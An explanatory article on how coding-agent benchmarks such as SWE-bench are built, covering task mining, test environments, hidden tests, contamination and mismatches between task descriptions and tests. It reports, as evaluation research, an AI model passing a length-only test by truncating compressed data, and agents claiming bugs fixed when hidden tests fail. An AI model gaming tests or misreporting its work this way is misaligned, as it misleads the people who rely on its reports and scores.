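# How coding-agent benchmarks are built, and how fixed external tests differ from agents checking their own work

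## What a coding-agent benchmark task contains and who decides it is solved

A coding-agent benchmark is a set of software tasks and a procedure for deciding whether an AI system has completed each one. The system receives a software project and a request, often a bug report, and returns changed code. A separate program, the grader, then runs tests on that code. The benchmark score is the share of tasks on which the tests pass.

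A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and looking at the output until it submits a result. The model cannot open a file by itself, so a program called the scaffold gives it tools and instructions and records what it does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many evaluations of coding agents, describes a fairly simple scaffold on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The model has a command line and two editing tools. It takes one action at a time and sees the result, and after each turn it gets a reminder of how much more text it may read and write.

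The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, assembled 2,294 tasks from the public history of 12 Python projects. They tested models that were not agents. Each model received the request and a selection of files, and had to write its change in a single response. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search tool picked the files. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness. OpenAI stopped reporting results on this subset in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), because of flawed tests and because models had seen the answers in training. The top score had reached 80.9% by then. Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed". SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor guide to the newest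 models, but it is still a useful example because nearly every part of a task is public.

### Repositories, issues, pull requests and tests

A repository is a project's folder plus the history of every file in it. An issue is a post about the project: a bug, a wish or a question. Anybody can open one on a public project. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the people who run the project discuss and then either merge into the project or reject. These definitions roughly follow those of GitHub, the website that hosts the SWE-bench projects. The change is written as a patch, or diff, which lists the lines to remove and add.

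A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a chosen input and reports a failure if the result differs from the expected one. Developers rerun a project's tests after a change to check whether it broke anything. They often add a test for a bug in the same pull request that fixes it, so SWE-bench can take its tasks from merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests.

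### One task taken apart

Django is a Python toolkit for building websites, and one SWE-bench task drawn from it is named django__django-11099. According to the SWE-bench dataset guide, the name consists of the repository's owner, the repository and the pull request number. The issue has a different number, 30257, on Django's own tracker.

Django has two username validators, which decide whether a string is acceptable as a username. One allows only unaccented letters and the other allows letters generally, accents included. Both compare the name with the same pattern:

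`^[\w.@+-]+$`

This pattern matches the start of the string, then one or more characters that are letters, digits, underscores or one of four punctuation marks, then the end of the string. The last symbol, `$`, causes the problem. Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that `$` in Python also matches just before a final newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Python's *re* documentation confirms this and adds that `\Z` matches only at the very end of the string. The pattern therefore accepts "joe" followed by a newline, although a newline is not on the list of allowed characters.

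The issue explains the problem in a short paragraph and suggests a fix. Grosse proposed starting the pattern with `\A` and ending it with `\Z`, called the change "trivial", and named the module that contains the two validators. An agent attempting the task gets the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix was applied.

The reference patch, the developers' own fix, is what a benchmark treats as a known correct answer. OpenAI's 2026 post prints it. It touches one file and makes the same replacement twice, once in each validator:

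```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The developers kept `^` where Grosse had suggested `\A` because, according to a comment on the issue, the two symbols behave identically outside Python's multi-line mode, which the validators do not use. An agent that submits either version has fixed the bug, which is why the grader runs tests instead of comparing the agent's patch with the reference patch.

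This task is very small, even for SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues found that the average reference patch adds or removes 32.8 lines, and that the average project has 438,000 lines of code outside its tests. This patch removes two lines and adds two, and the issue more or less dictates the change. A pass shows little more than that an agent can carry out a precise instruction inside a large project. It may show even less if the model has memorized the patch. OpenAI printed this patch because Google's Gemini 3 Flash had reproduced it from memory when prompted with the task's identifier.

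### What the tests have to check

The grader uses two groups of tests, which OpenAI defined most clearly in 2024. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and passes after the reference patch is applied. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the patch, and is used to check that features that already worked still do.

For the newline bug, a fail-to-pass test has to give a validator a username that ends in a newline and require an error. Stripped to its core, it looks like this:

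```python
v = validators.ASCIIUsernameValidator()
with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
    v("trailingnewline\n")
```

On the old code, the validator accepts the name, no error appears, and the test fails. On the repaired code, the validator raises the error and the test passes. In a later Django release, *test_validators.py* makes this check for both validators. The same two tests also check names that must remain acceptable, including "joe", "René" and "jean-marc", because a patch that rejected every username would pass the newline check and fail only on the acceptable names.

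Pass-to-pass tests check that a fix has not broken existing behaviour. The same Django file has tests for password rules: minimum length, passwords that are too common, and passwords made only of digits. A fix to usernames should not change these rules, so their tests would belong in this group. If an agent reorganised some of the login code while making the fix and broke the minimum-length rule, the newline test would pass but the password test would fail. Jimenez and colleagues report that every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, 40% of tasks have two or more, and a median of 51 further tests per task check existing behaviour.

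Even so, tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. While the Django fix was under review, a reviewer named Tim noticed that its tests did not try a newline at the *start* of a username. The patch's developer looked into it and confirmed that the validators already rejected such names. The later test file still contains no example of one. So imagine a patch that changes `$` to `\Z` but also switches on multi-line mode. It would accept a newline followed by "joe", because `^` would now match after the newline, and it would still give the right answer for every username in that file. This would be a false pass: a submission that passes the tests without properly meeting the request. (The example is contrived, and an agent would have to go out of its way to write that patch. On larger tasks the untested cases are easier to stumble into.)

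### Resolved or unresolved

A task counts as resolved only if all its fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. An agent that repairs both validators but breaks one password rule gets no credit, the same as an agent that submits nothing.

Grading is automatic. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the grader prepares a container (an isolated environment with the software versions the project needs), applies the agent's patch, runs the tests, determines whether the patch resolves the issue, and writes a report. It saves the applied patch and the tests' full output, so anyone with the logs can trace a result to a particular failing test.

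SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* separates "unresolved" tasks, where the tests ran and did not all pass, from "errors", where the grader could not produce a result. An error can come from a patch that does not fit the files, a container that fails to start, or a run that takes too long. Only the bad patch is clearly the agent's fault. But the headline figure is the percentage of tasks resolved, so an error lowers it just as a wrong answer does. Someone comparing two close scores should check how many errors each run had.

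The rule also doesn't reward readable code or penalise a clumsy repair that works, unless a test measures those things.

### Who supplies the verdict

In the Django task, Django's own developers effectively decide whether the task is solved, because they wrote the tests. They did so for their own purposes, before anyone thought of grading an agent with them. The benchmark's builders chose which of those tests count, and the agent has no part in the decision. Other evaluations assign the decision differently. There are five main arrangements, and each measures something different.

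- Hidden tests, fixed in advance. The grader runs tests that the agent has never seen, and runs them only after the agent has submitted. The question is whether the code meets a standard somebody else set, when the agent had only the written request to go on.
- External tests that the agent may run while it works. Somebody else writes the newline test, but the agent can run it, look at the failure and try again. The question is whether the agent can get to working code when it has a dependable signal to steer by.
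- Checks the agent writes or chooses itself. The agent might write a three-line script that gives "joe" plus a newline to a validator, and stop when the script prints an error. The question is at what point the agent treats its work as finished.
- The agent's own checks, followed by a hidden grade. The agent stops when its script satisfies it, and the grader then runs tests the agent did not write. The question is how often the agent is right when it reports success.
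- Human review. A developer reads the patch, and perhaps tries it out. The question is whether somebody responsible for the project would accept the code.

The agent's own check and the hidden tests can disagree about the same patch. Suppose an agent changes only the validator for unaccented letters, tries "joe" plus a newline on it, gets the expected error, and reports the bug fixed. Hidden tests that try both validators, as Django's later test file does, would fail, and the task would be marked unresolved. This is a silent miss, meaning that the agent reports a request as done although its hidden tests fail. Without the hidden tests, nobody would know the bug remained, at least until a user entered a name with a newline.

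The multi-line patch has the opposite problem. It would pass both the agent's script and the tests in Django's file, but a reviewer who asked Tim's question would catch the mistake. Human review can find problems that no test covers, but it costs far more than running a program. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses human review. Experts write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls the approach "resource-intensive" and increasingly necessary.

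Hidden tests can also be wrong, so when they disagree with an agent's own check, the agent isn't necessarily mistaken. A test that requires a detail the issue never mentioned will reject good code that lacks it, and the agent's check may then be more accurate.

Most benchmark runs combine two of these arrangements, since the agent tests its own work before the hidden tests grade it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examines agents' own testing on SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent, a lightweight scaffold in which writing tests is optional. Agents in this setting can check a patch with the project's existing tests or with temporary tests of their own, some of which simply print values for the agent to inspect. The final score therefore depends on both how well an agent writes code and how well it checks it. An agent that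 misses a bug in its first draft will do worse than one that writes the same draft, then finds and fixes the bug through testing.

In SWE-bench, the agent does not see the fail-to-pass tests that will grade it, because they come with the developers' pull request. Many of the pass-to-pass tests, which by definition pass on the original code, were presumably already in the repository, so the agent can run them, though it does not know which ones the grader will use. In the newline task, an agent that runs Django's existing password tests after its edit gets outside feedback on whether it broke anything. For the newline itself, it has only Grosse's description and any check it writes.

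A resolve rate also doesn't show whether the agent thought it had solved each task. Two agents could each fail 20 of 100 tasks and get the same score, even if one reported being stuck on all 20 and the other claimed to have solved all 20. Telling them apart requires comparing each agent's final reports with the grader's results.

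## Choosing repositories and turning past changes into tasks

Most coding-agent benchmarks have obtained their tasks by mining the history of public projects, as SWE-bench did for the Django newline task. Mining takes relatively little work because the laborious parts of a task, a working solution and tests that can verify one, already exist. But it only picks up changes that suit the procedure, and any of them may have been in a model's training data.

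### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues took the 100 most downloaded Python packages in August 2023, checked which licences allowed free use, and ended up with 12 projects. They wanted popular projects because these tend to have good documentation, clear rules for contributors and plenty of tests. Together, the projects had 93,139 pull requests.

A script then picked out the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. To find the issue, it searched for phrases such as "fixes #24" in the pull request's title, description and commit messages (a commit is one saved step in a project's history). It counted any file with a word like "test" in its path as a test file. That left 11,407 candidates, about one in eight.

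The script also split each candidate's changes in two. The edits to test files became the test patch, and everything else became the reference patch. The builders then ran every candidate through the same steps:

1. Restore the project to its base commit, the version from which the pull request started.
2. Install the project and the packages it needs.
3. Apply the test patch, run the tests and record the results.
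4. Apply the reference patch and run the same tests again.
5. Compare the two records to find the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

A candidate dropped out if any step failed, if no test went from fail to pass, or if the first run produced the errors Python gives when a test uses a function or class that doesn't exist. Those errors meant the developer had made up a name while writing the fix, and an agent working from the issue would have had to guess it. This left 2,294 tasks, a fifth of the candidates and 2.5% of the original pull requests.

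Survival rates differed a lot between projects. Requests, a library for fetching web pages, kept 44 of its 84 candidates, while Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes, kept 57 of 787. Django kept 850 of 2,880. Django therefore supplies 37% of SWE-bench, and together with SymPy, an algebra package, it supplies more than half. A high SWE-bench score could owe a good deal to familiarity with two projects. (Some later benchmarks limit this. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, took at most 100 tasks from any repository.)

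### What the filters leave out

The SWE-bench figures combine the effects of several filters. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on a far larger scale in *SWE-rebench V2*, mainly to make training tasks, and counted what was left after each filter.

| After this filter | Pull requests left | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | – |
| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
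| Also has a linked issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Repository is popular and active enough | 583,809 | 72% |
| Project builds and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

The two strictest filters are the linked issue and the working build. Developers make many changes without an issue, such as tidying up ugly code, so requiring one tilts a benchmark towards things that users complain about, which are mostly bugs. *SWE-bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of feature requests among SWE-bench's issues at about 9%. The rule against invented names also favours bugs, because a new feature usually adds new functions.

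Requiring tests excludes documentation changes, most visual design work, and whole projects whose developers don't write tests, so agents are evaluated only in fairly well-kept codebases. Requiring a merge limits the tasks to changes that the maintainers agreed to make. Maintainers also get requests that they ought to turn down, and a mined benchmark includes none of these.

The surviving changes are also small. Jimenez and colleagues found that the median reference patch changes one function and about 15 lines. Deng and colleagues report that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Their own benchmark excludes edits of up to ten lines, and its reference patches average 107 lines across four files.

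Two benchmarks with the same label can contain quite different work because their selection rules differ. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) compared 2,487 reference patches from five benchmarks on how widely each change spreads across the project, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how central the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. Of the three "feature" benchmarks they compared, FEA-Bench takes pull requests that add functions or classes, FeatBench takes only those that modify existing functions, and FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code and has the agent restore the behaviour. A team that wants to know whether an agent can build features would get a different answer from each, so it should probably look at the selection rules before the scores.

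### Building an environment for every task

Mining a list of candidates only involves processing text. Running the tests is much harder, because a project needs a particular version of its programming language, compatible versions of other packages, the right command to start the tests, and sometimes a compiler or system libraries. An old commit needs all of these as they were at the time. If one is missing, the tests fail for reasons unrelated to the bug, and the candidate is useless.

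Jimenez and colleagues did this work by hand. They made one setup for each release version of a project, because old versions need old packages. A separate setup for every task would have been the most reliable, but would have taken far too much work. For each release, they read the project's documentation and code to work out the Python version, the packages and the installation command. Failures to install, patch or run still generally removed about half of the candidates. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, professional engineers wrote the build instructions for each container and refined them until the project and its tests ran.

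Wang and colleagues built a pipeline that automatically sets up environments for running a repository's tests. It starts with a template for the container recipe, with blanks for details such as the language version and installation commands. A language model reads the repository and fills in the blanks. If the build fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The pipeline then checks that the tests start. On 2,377 Python pull requests, it produced working environments for 2.37 times as many as SetUpAgent did, an earlier system that extracts commands from a project's documentation.

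Test results are also hard to parse because test programs print them in many formats. When the standard parsers fail, a model writes a new one, and the pipeline makes a test fail on purpose to check whether the new parser reports the failure. Without this step, the final dataset would have been 16% smaller.

The pipeline started from 137,048 pull requests and got 28,513 of them running. Of those, 11,133 passed the later quality checks, covering 3,971 repositories and 11 languages. The average task took about 67 minutes to process. The pipeline got 41% of Python and Go candidates running, but only 19% of those in Rust and about a tenth of those in C, C++ and C#. Automation therefore makes many more projects usable, but it still favours software that is easy to install.

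*SWE-bench++* also recovers many of the feature requests that older pipelines threw away. If the new tests won't build on the old code because they use something that doesn't exist yet, the pipeline treats this as evidence that the feature was missing. It then uses the newly added tests that pass after the change. Some of these tests depend on names invented in the original change, so the pipeline has to add some of those names to the request as hints. In a hand-labelled sample of 488 tasks, 38.5% of the issues were feature requests.

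Badertdinov and colleagues reduced the setup work further by having their agent make a single attempt per repository, on the most recent task, and reusing the result for all the repository's older tasks. Setup succeeded for about 20% of the repositories. The language model cost only about $1,900 in total, or less than nine cents per repository, but the 583,809 container builds took about 26,400 hours of machine time, and the environments they kept fill 26 tebibytes of storage.

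Many of the failed repositories were probably buildable. On 103 tasks with a known working setup, the agent's success rate rose from 27.1% with one attempt to 62.7% with ten. Common causes of failure included the wrong compiler version, a missing system library, and packages that require a company login. Much commercial software needs several services running at once, such as a separate database and a message queue. Extra attempts would not help with that software, because each of these environments is a single container.

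### Tasks from other sources

An engineer can instead write the request, the solution and the tests specifically for the benchmark. DeepSWE has 113 such tasks in 91 repositories. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), no project ever merged any of the changes, and the builders wrote the tests by hand from the specification. The top four models on DeepSWE's leaderboard scored around 72%, within 0.9 points of one another, so the benchmark no longer separates them.

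*ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 100 tasks of this type. For each one, an engineer who knows a codebase proposes a change to a recent version of it, and a reviewer must approve the draft before anyone builds the task. The engineer may not use a bug that someone has already publicly fixed, and must write the solution without AI help. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, and the final tasks came from 17 of them. The median request is only 148 words long, but the median solution changes 471 lines.

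The main advantage is that no model can have seen the solution. The tests can also be designed to accept any reasonable solution, whereas a test taken from a repository's history only had to confirm one developer's patch. The weakness is that a small group decides what counts as a realistic request. Vrdoljak and colleagues also selected the final tasks to be hard for current models, and they give partial credit. The top score of 67.3%, from Claude Opus 5.5, is therefore a poor estimate of how often that model would complete an engineer's everyday requests.

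Companies' private code is another source. Deng and colleagues bought repositories from startups and made 276 tasks from 18 of those repositories. They also made 731 public tasks and 858 unpublished ones from open projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who redistributes modified code to share it on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons, but that is a guess. Purchased code gives much firmer protection against training on the tasks, and it is closer to what commercial programmers work on. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks made from it, so they have to trust the builder that the tests are fair.

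In 2025, models did far worse on the commercial tasks, drawn from startup code, than on the public ones. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of enterprise codebases. That may well be right, but models that remembered some of the public code would also do better on the public tasks, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

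Requests can also come from people using a coding assistant at work. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Harvest from such sessions inside Meta. Each of its 132 tasks pairs the exact words a developer typed with the code change Meta accepted afterwards. The developers use internal vocabulary without explaining it, point to an existing example to copy, or say that something "is not working properly" and leave the agent to find out why, so their requests don't read much like GitHub issues. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and new features are the largest groups of tasks, and bug fixes are a smaller share.

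Old versions of Meta's code are hard to run because the surrounding tools expire after 30 to 365 days and the search services only cover the latest version. For each task, Jha and colleagues therefore take the current code and remove one accepted change from it. As the code is updated, fewer of these changes can be removed cleanly, so the benchmark regularly needs new tasks. Nobody outside Meta can run the benchmark, because the code belongs to Meta.

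This is probably the most relevant kind of test for a company choosing an assistant, but it has its own selection effect. A session qualifies only if the developer kept the assistant's code, the change entered the codebase, and a single conversation led to it. This excludes requests where the assistant failed so badly that the developer gave up, so Harvest may make agents look somewhat better than they are in daily use.

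*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from whole programs instead of requests. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the SQLite database. The agent gets the user documentation and a working copy of the program without its source code, which it can run but not read. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way, in any language. Another agent, with access to the original source, wrote the 248,853 hidden tests by trying inputs and recording what the program did.

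*ProgramBench* needs no issue, pull request or existing tests, only a project that compiles into a program. If the agent is unsure what the program should do, it can run the original. But rebuilding a whole program differs from changing one line in someone else's, so a *ProgramBench* score is weak evidence of how well an agent does maintenance work. In May 2026, none of nine models passed all the tests on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

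### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or solutions. Mined tasks inherently carry this risk because the issue, discussion, fix and tests are all public, as is every later version of the project, which contains the fix.

OpenAI investigated this in February 2026 by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, then had 15 turns to get task-specific details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change its questions between turns and write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information came out at each turn, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself.

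All three models reproduced parts of patches or task descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given the identifier and part of the text of an issue about an unnecessary database query, and it answered with the exact condition that Django's developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix in Astropy, an astronomy package, and quoted the comment above the changed lines word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited the newline patch in this same probe.

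OpenAI's post shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores, because it doesn't count the affected tasks for each model. A model that reproduces a patch during 15 turns of questioning also may not use it in an ordinary task. GPT-5.2's normal attempts are more informative. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, including one whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. Its written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. I expect contamination to matter most in cases like this, where memory supplies a detail missing from the request, because a model without that memory could write a sensible fix and still fail.

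*The SWE-Bench Illusion* tested whether models could name the file containing a bug from the issue text alone, without the repository. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, against at most 53% on repositories outside SWE-bench. Their word-for-word overlap with the original code was also higher on SWE-bench, up to 35% against 18%. Part of the gap could come from general familiarity, since a model that has read a lot about Django will know where Django keeps its validators without having seen the particular fix. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test aimed at the particular task. Human experts reveal an issue piece by piece, from broad to specific, and check after each round whether the model has mentioned a detail they haven't shown it yet.

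Builders can also compare passing solutions with the reference patches. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this and found the two too different to suggest copying. The comparison works for long changes, but it would not help on the newline task, because an agent that follows the issue writes nearly the same two lines as an agent that remembers them.

Models that have seen a program's code don't always score well when rebuilding it. The source of the *ProgramBench* programs is public, and some of it has been for many years, yet no model fully rebuilt any of them. Yang and colleagues also made the models write in a different language from the original, so that remembered code would be harder to reuse. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and stayed about the same for the rest. If the scores had depended mostly on memory, they should have fallen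 for every model. The two Claude models might have scored lower because they could reuse less remembered code, or just because the new language was less convenient.

Vetto suggests a possible explanation in *ProgramBench Vetted*, its set of 50 tasks in the same format. A model may have read a program's source and still be unable to recover it from the program's behaviour. That seems plausible, but Vetto offers an argument rather than a measurement, and it builds such tasks itself. The newline task, by contrast, has a four-line patch that a model could recite. Contamination is therefore a bigger worry for short, well-known fixes than for whole programs.

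### What cut-off dates and private code can fix

One remedy is to use only changes made after a model's training data ends, so that the model is unlikely to have memorised them. *SWE-rebench* (2025), the predecessor of *SWE-rebench V2*, does this with an automated pipeline that can keep collecting new tasks. Wang and colleagues call the date rule a strong heuristic rather than a guarantee, because the code may have appeared elsewhere earlier. For example, a developer might have posted the fix in the issue's comments months before the merge.

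Fresh tasks also become outdated as new models are released, because a later model may have trained on them. If the builders replace the tasks, this year's score and last year's come from different sets, and a rise could mean that the agents improved or that the tasks got easier. Running the old and new models on the same fresh set avoids this problem, as long as the set is newer than both models. Newer tasks can still have tests that reject correct work.

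Private code keeps the solution off the public internet, as long as the company never published it and nobody leaks it during testing. But the 858 unpublished tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* come from open repositories, so a model may have seen the code and even the fixes. Keeping these tasks secret mainly stops developers from tuning their agents to them. A much higher score on the public tasks than on the unpublished ones would be a warning sign, but similar scores would not rule out memorisation of both.

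The copyleft licences seem to have only partly prevented contamination. OpenAI's probe found some in *SWE-Bench Pro*, though it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch. OpenAI recommended the benchmark on that basis, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because of broken tasks. Leading systems solve almost every task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition that blocks agents from looking up the fixes during a run. Its builders acknowledge that the block doesn't prevent memorisation in training, since the fixes are older than the models.

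Newly written tasks initially offer the best protection against models having trained on the solutions, but they lose it once those solutions are public. Vrdoljak and colleagues checked their 100 tasks for overlap with 93 public datasets, then released 24 and withheld the other 76. Outsiders can judge the quality of the work from the released tasks, and the withheld ones should remain usable after models have trained on the 24.

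## Writing the task description and the hidden tests

A task kept out of training data can still be unfair. The agent works from the description and the grader runs the hidden tests, so a score means little unless the two set the same requirements. In a mined task, nobody wrote them to match. A user wrote the issue that serves as the description, while a developer wrote the fix, often after a long exchange with the maintainers, and wrote the tests knowing what the fix looked like. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of *SWE-Bench Pro*, traces many faulty tasks to this history. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for other valid solutions. This doesn't harm the project, where only one patch has to pass, but a benchmark runs the same tests on patches from agents that have never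 seen the original.

### Tested, required and reference behaviour

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe a task using three sets of behaviour:

- T, the tested behaviour: everything the hidden tests check.
- D, the required behaviour: everything the description states outright, plus whatever follows from it and from the repository's documented behaviour.
- R, the reference behaviour: everything the reference patch does, including choices that the developers could have made differently.

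They assume that every task is well formed, meaning that each set lies inside the next:

T ⊆ D ⊆ R

An incorrect patch can pass the tests when some behaviour is in D but outside T. In the newline task, the handling of usernames that *begin* with a newline is one example, which is why the contrived multi-line patch would pass.

Behaviour that is in T but outside D causes false rejections, because an agent can do everything the description requires and still fail. The formula assumes there is no such behaviour. That assumption works for Yao and colleagues, who re-examine only submissions that have already passed, but many real tasks break it. Builders can easily ensure that T lies inside R by discarding any test that the reference patch fails. They can't run a program to check that T lies inside D, because D is prose, so someone has to read it and judge.

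### Behaviour that no test checks

Tests can miss a central requirement of a task, as in a *SWE-Bench Pro* task from NodeBB, a program for running internet forums. The description says that people should be able to register with an invitation token and no email address. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a review of 100 tasks from the benchmark, both of the task's tests supply an email address, so a patch that still required one would pass.

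Tests written specially for a benchmark can have the same weakness. Yao and colleagues give an example from DeepSWE, where a task involves saving compressed snapshots and the tests compare only the length of the compressed data. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted code that truncated the data whenever it was too long, with a comment about forcing it to be smaller. The code passed, although the truncated data couldn't be decompressed. A test that decompressed a snapshot and checked its contents would have caught this.

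### Tests that check more than the description requires

Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. In the issue used for the task pylint-4551, a user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that give the intended type of a value. The user gives the example of a class that takes an argument written `a: str = None`, and would like to see "something like" `a : String` in the diagram.

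The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

This name appears nowhere in the issue. An agent could read the type hints inside an existing function, or give its own helper a different name, and still draw a correct diagram. Python would then stop at the import line and run none of the tests in that file, including any unrelated to type hints. SWE-bench's filter against invented names was meant to remove tasks like this, but it missed this one.

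The mismatch in sympy-18199 has a different origin. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means finding numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The issue points out that the function misses a root when a is itself divisible by p. For example, 17 × 17 leaves no remainder when divided by 17, so x = 0 solves x⁵ ≡ 17 × 17 (mod 17), but the function doesn't return it. An agent can fix this by checking for that case and adding zero to the answer.

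However, the original pull request resolved three issues, and the task description contains only one of them. The pull request also made the function work for composite moduli, where p is a product of smaller numbers. This takes much more work. For example, x² ≡ 4 (mod 15) has the roots 2, 7, 8 and 13, and one way to find them is to solve the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5, then combine the answers. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

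OpenAI called the pylint tests "narrow", because they enforce one way of writing the solution, and the SymPy tests "wide", because they cover functionality that nobody requested. Among the hard SWE-bench Verified tasks OpenAI audited, narrow tests were about twice as common as wide ones. Adding the text of the two missing issues would make the SymPy task fair without changing its tests. To fix the pylint task, the builders would have to reveal the function's name or write tests that don't use it.

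### When an unstated detail is fair

A task description can't list every input, and hidden tests would be pointless if it did. *Relic* (2026) allows hidden test cases but not hidden requirements. If the description says that a program must read any valid JSON file (a common text format for data), the tests can use a JSON file that the agent has never seen. If it requires support for JSON and CSV, the tests must not also require support for YAML.

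Many cases are less clear. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, propose a useful thought experiment. Imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the description, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. Each writes a correct solution. Would all of these solutions pass? Aggarwal and Hu grade the answer on a four-point scale:

1. The tests check what the description states, almost word for word.
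2. They add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error.
3. They check visible behaviour but insist on one valid choice among several, such as an exact message.
4. They check how the developer wrote the fix, for example by using a new name that the description doesn't mention.

The name `get_annotation` is a clear case of level 4. The problem in the Django task django-16667 is harder to spot because the test checks only a returned value. According to the issue, Django's date widget crashes when somebody submits an enormous year, month or day, and it shouldn't. The test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0". But the widget already returns other invalid dates as the user submitted them, so a developer could reasonably do the same here, which would stop the crash but fail the test.

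The repository can also supply details that the description leaves out. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on video game logic, requires builders to find evidence for every constant or rule that a test relies on in the code the agent can see. If there is none, they must change the description or the test. The agent still has to read the project to find these details, but that is part of its job.

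### What the mismatches do to scores

Aggarwal and Hu tested whether strict tests caused submissions to fail. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified that two language-model judges had rated 3 or 4, and had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests' excessive requirements. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, all from the 30 best public submissions, and 61% passed. Counting these as solved would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total, or up to 12 percentage points.

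Some of these patches may be incorrect, since looser tests can also admit bad work. When the model had to loosen the tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is therefore better evidence than the 61% alone. Looser tests would also give some submissions 27 more tasks than others, or 5.4 points, so strict tests could rank two closely matched submissions in the wrong order.

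A hidden test can be fair even when it fails because a name is missing from the agent's code. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend a project in stages, with a new specification at each stage. Of the 1,304 stages that failed, 236 did so because the hidden tests wouldn't compile against the agent's code. The agent was responsible in 228 of these, most often because of a missing name, a wrong type or a duplicate declaration. Of the missing names, 44.1% were in that stage's specification and another 30.5% were in an earlier one, so the agents had been given about three quarters of the names and failed to use them. An auditor who saw only the error message would have trouble telling these cases from the pylint case.

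### Adding requirements to the description

The simplest way to shrink the gap is to tell the agent more. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng and colleagues had people rewrite each issue as a problem statement and add a list of requirements based on the tests and the reference patch. Where the tests use new functions or classes, the description also gives their names. Reviewers separately dropped tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. This approach would have solved the pylint problem, and probably the SymPy one.

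The drawback of a detailed description is that it leaves the agent less to work out. One description in the benchmark asks the agent to add Google Books as a source of information for a library catalogue. According to Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, it runs to 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 names from the code. It specifies which list to extend and in which file, which function should fetch the data, and when the program should use Google Books. It even specifies that if a search finds several books, the program should log a warning and skip them. A good engineer might have thought of that without help, but this task can't show whether an agent would.

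Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how well models implement a change when given significant detail, not how well models resolve ambiguity. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore treats an original issue and a curated specification as different test conditions, and recommends reporting where any added requirements came from and when they were added. Some additions do more than clarify the request. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that long requirement sections often transcribed the reference patch.

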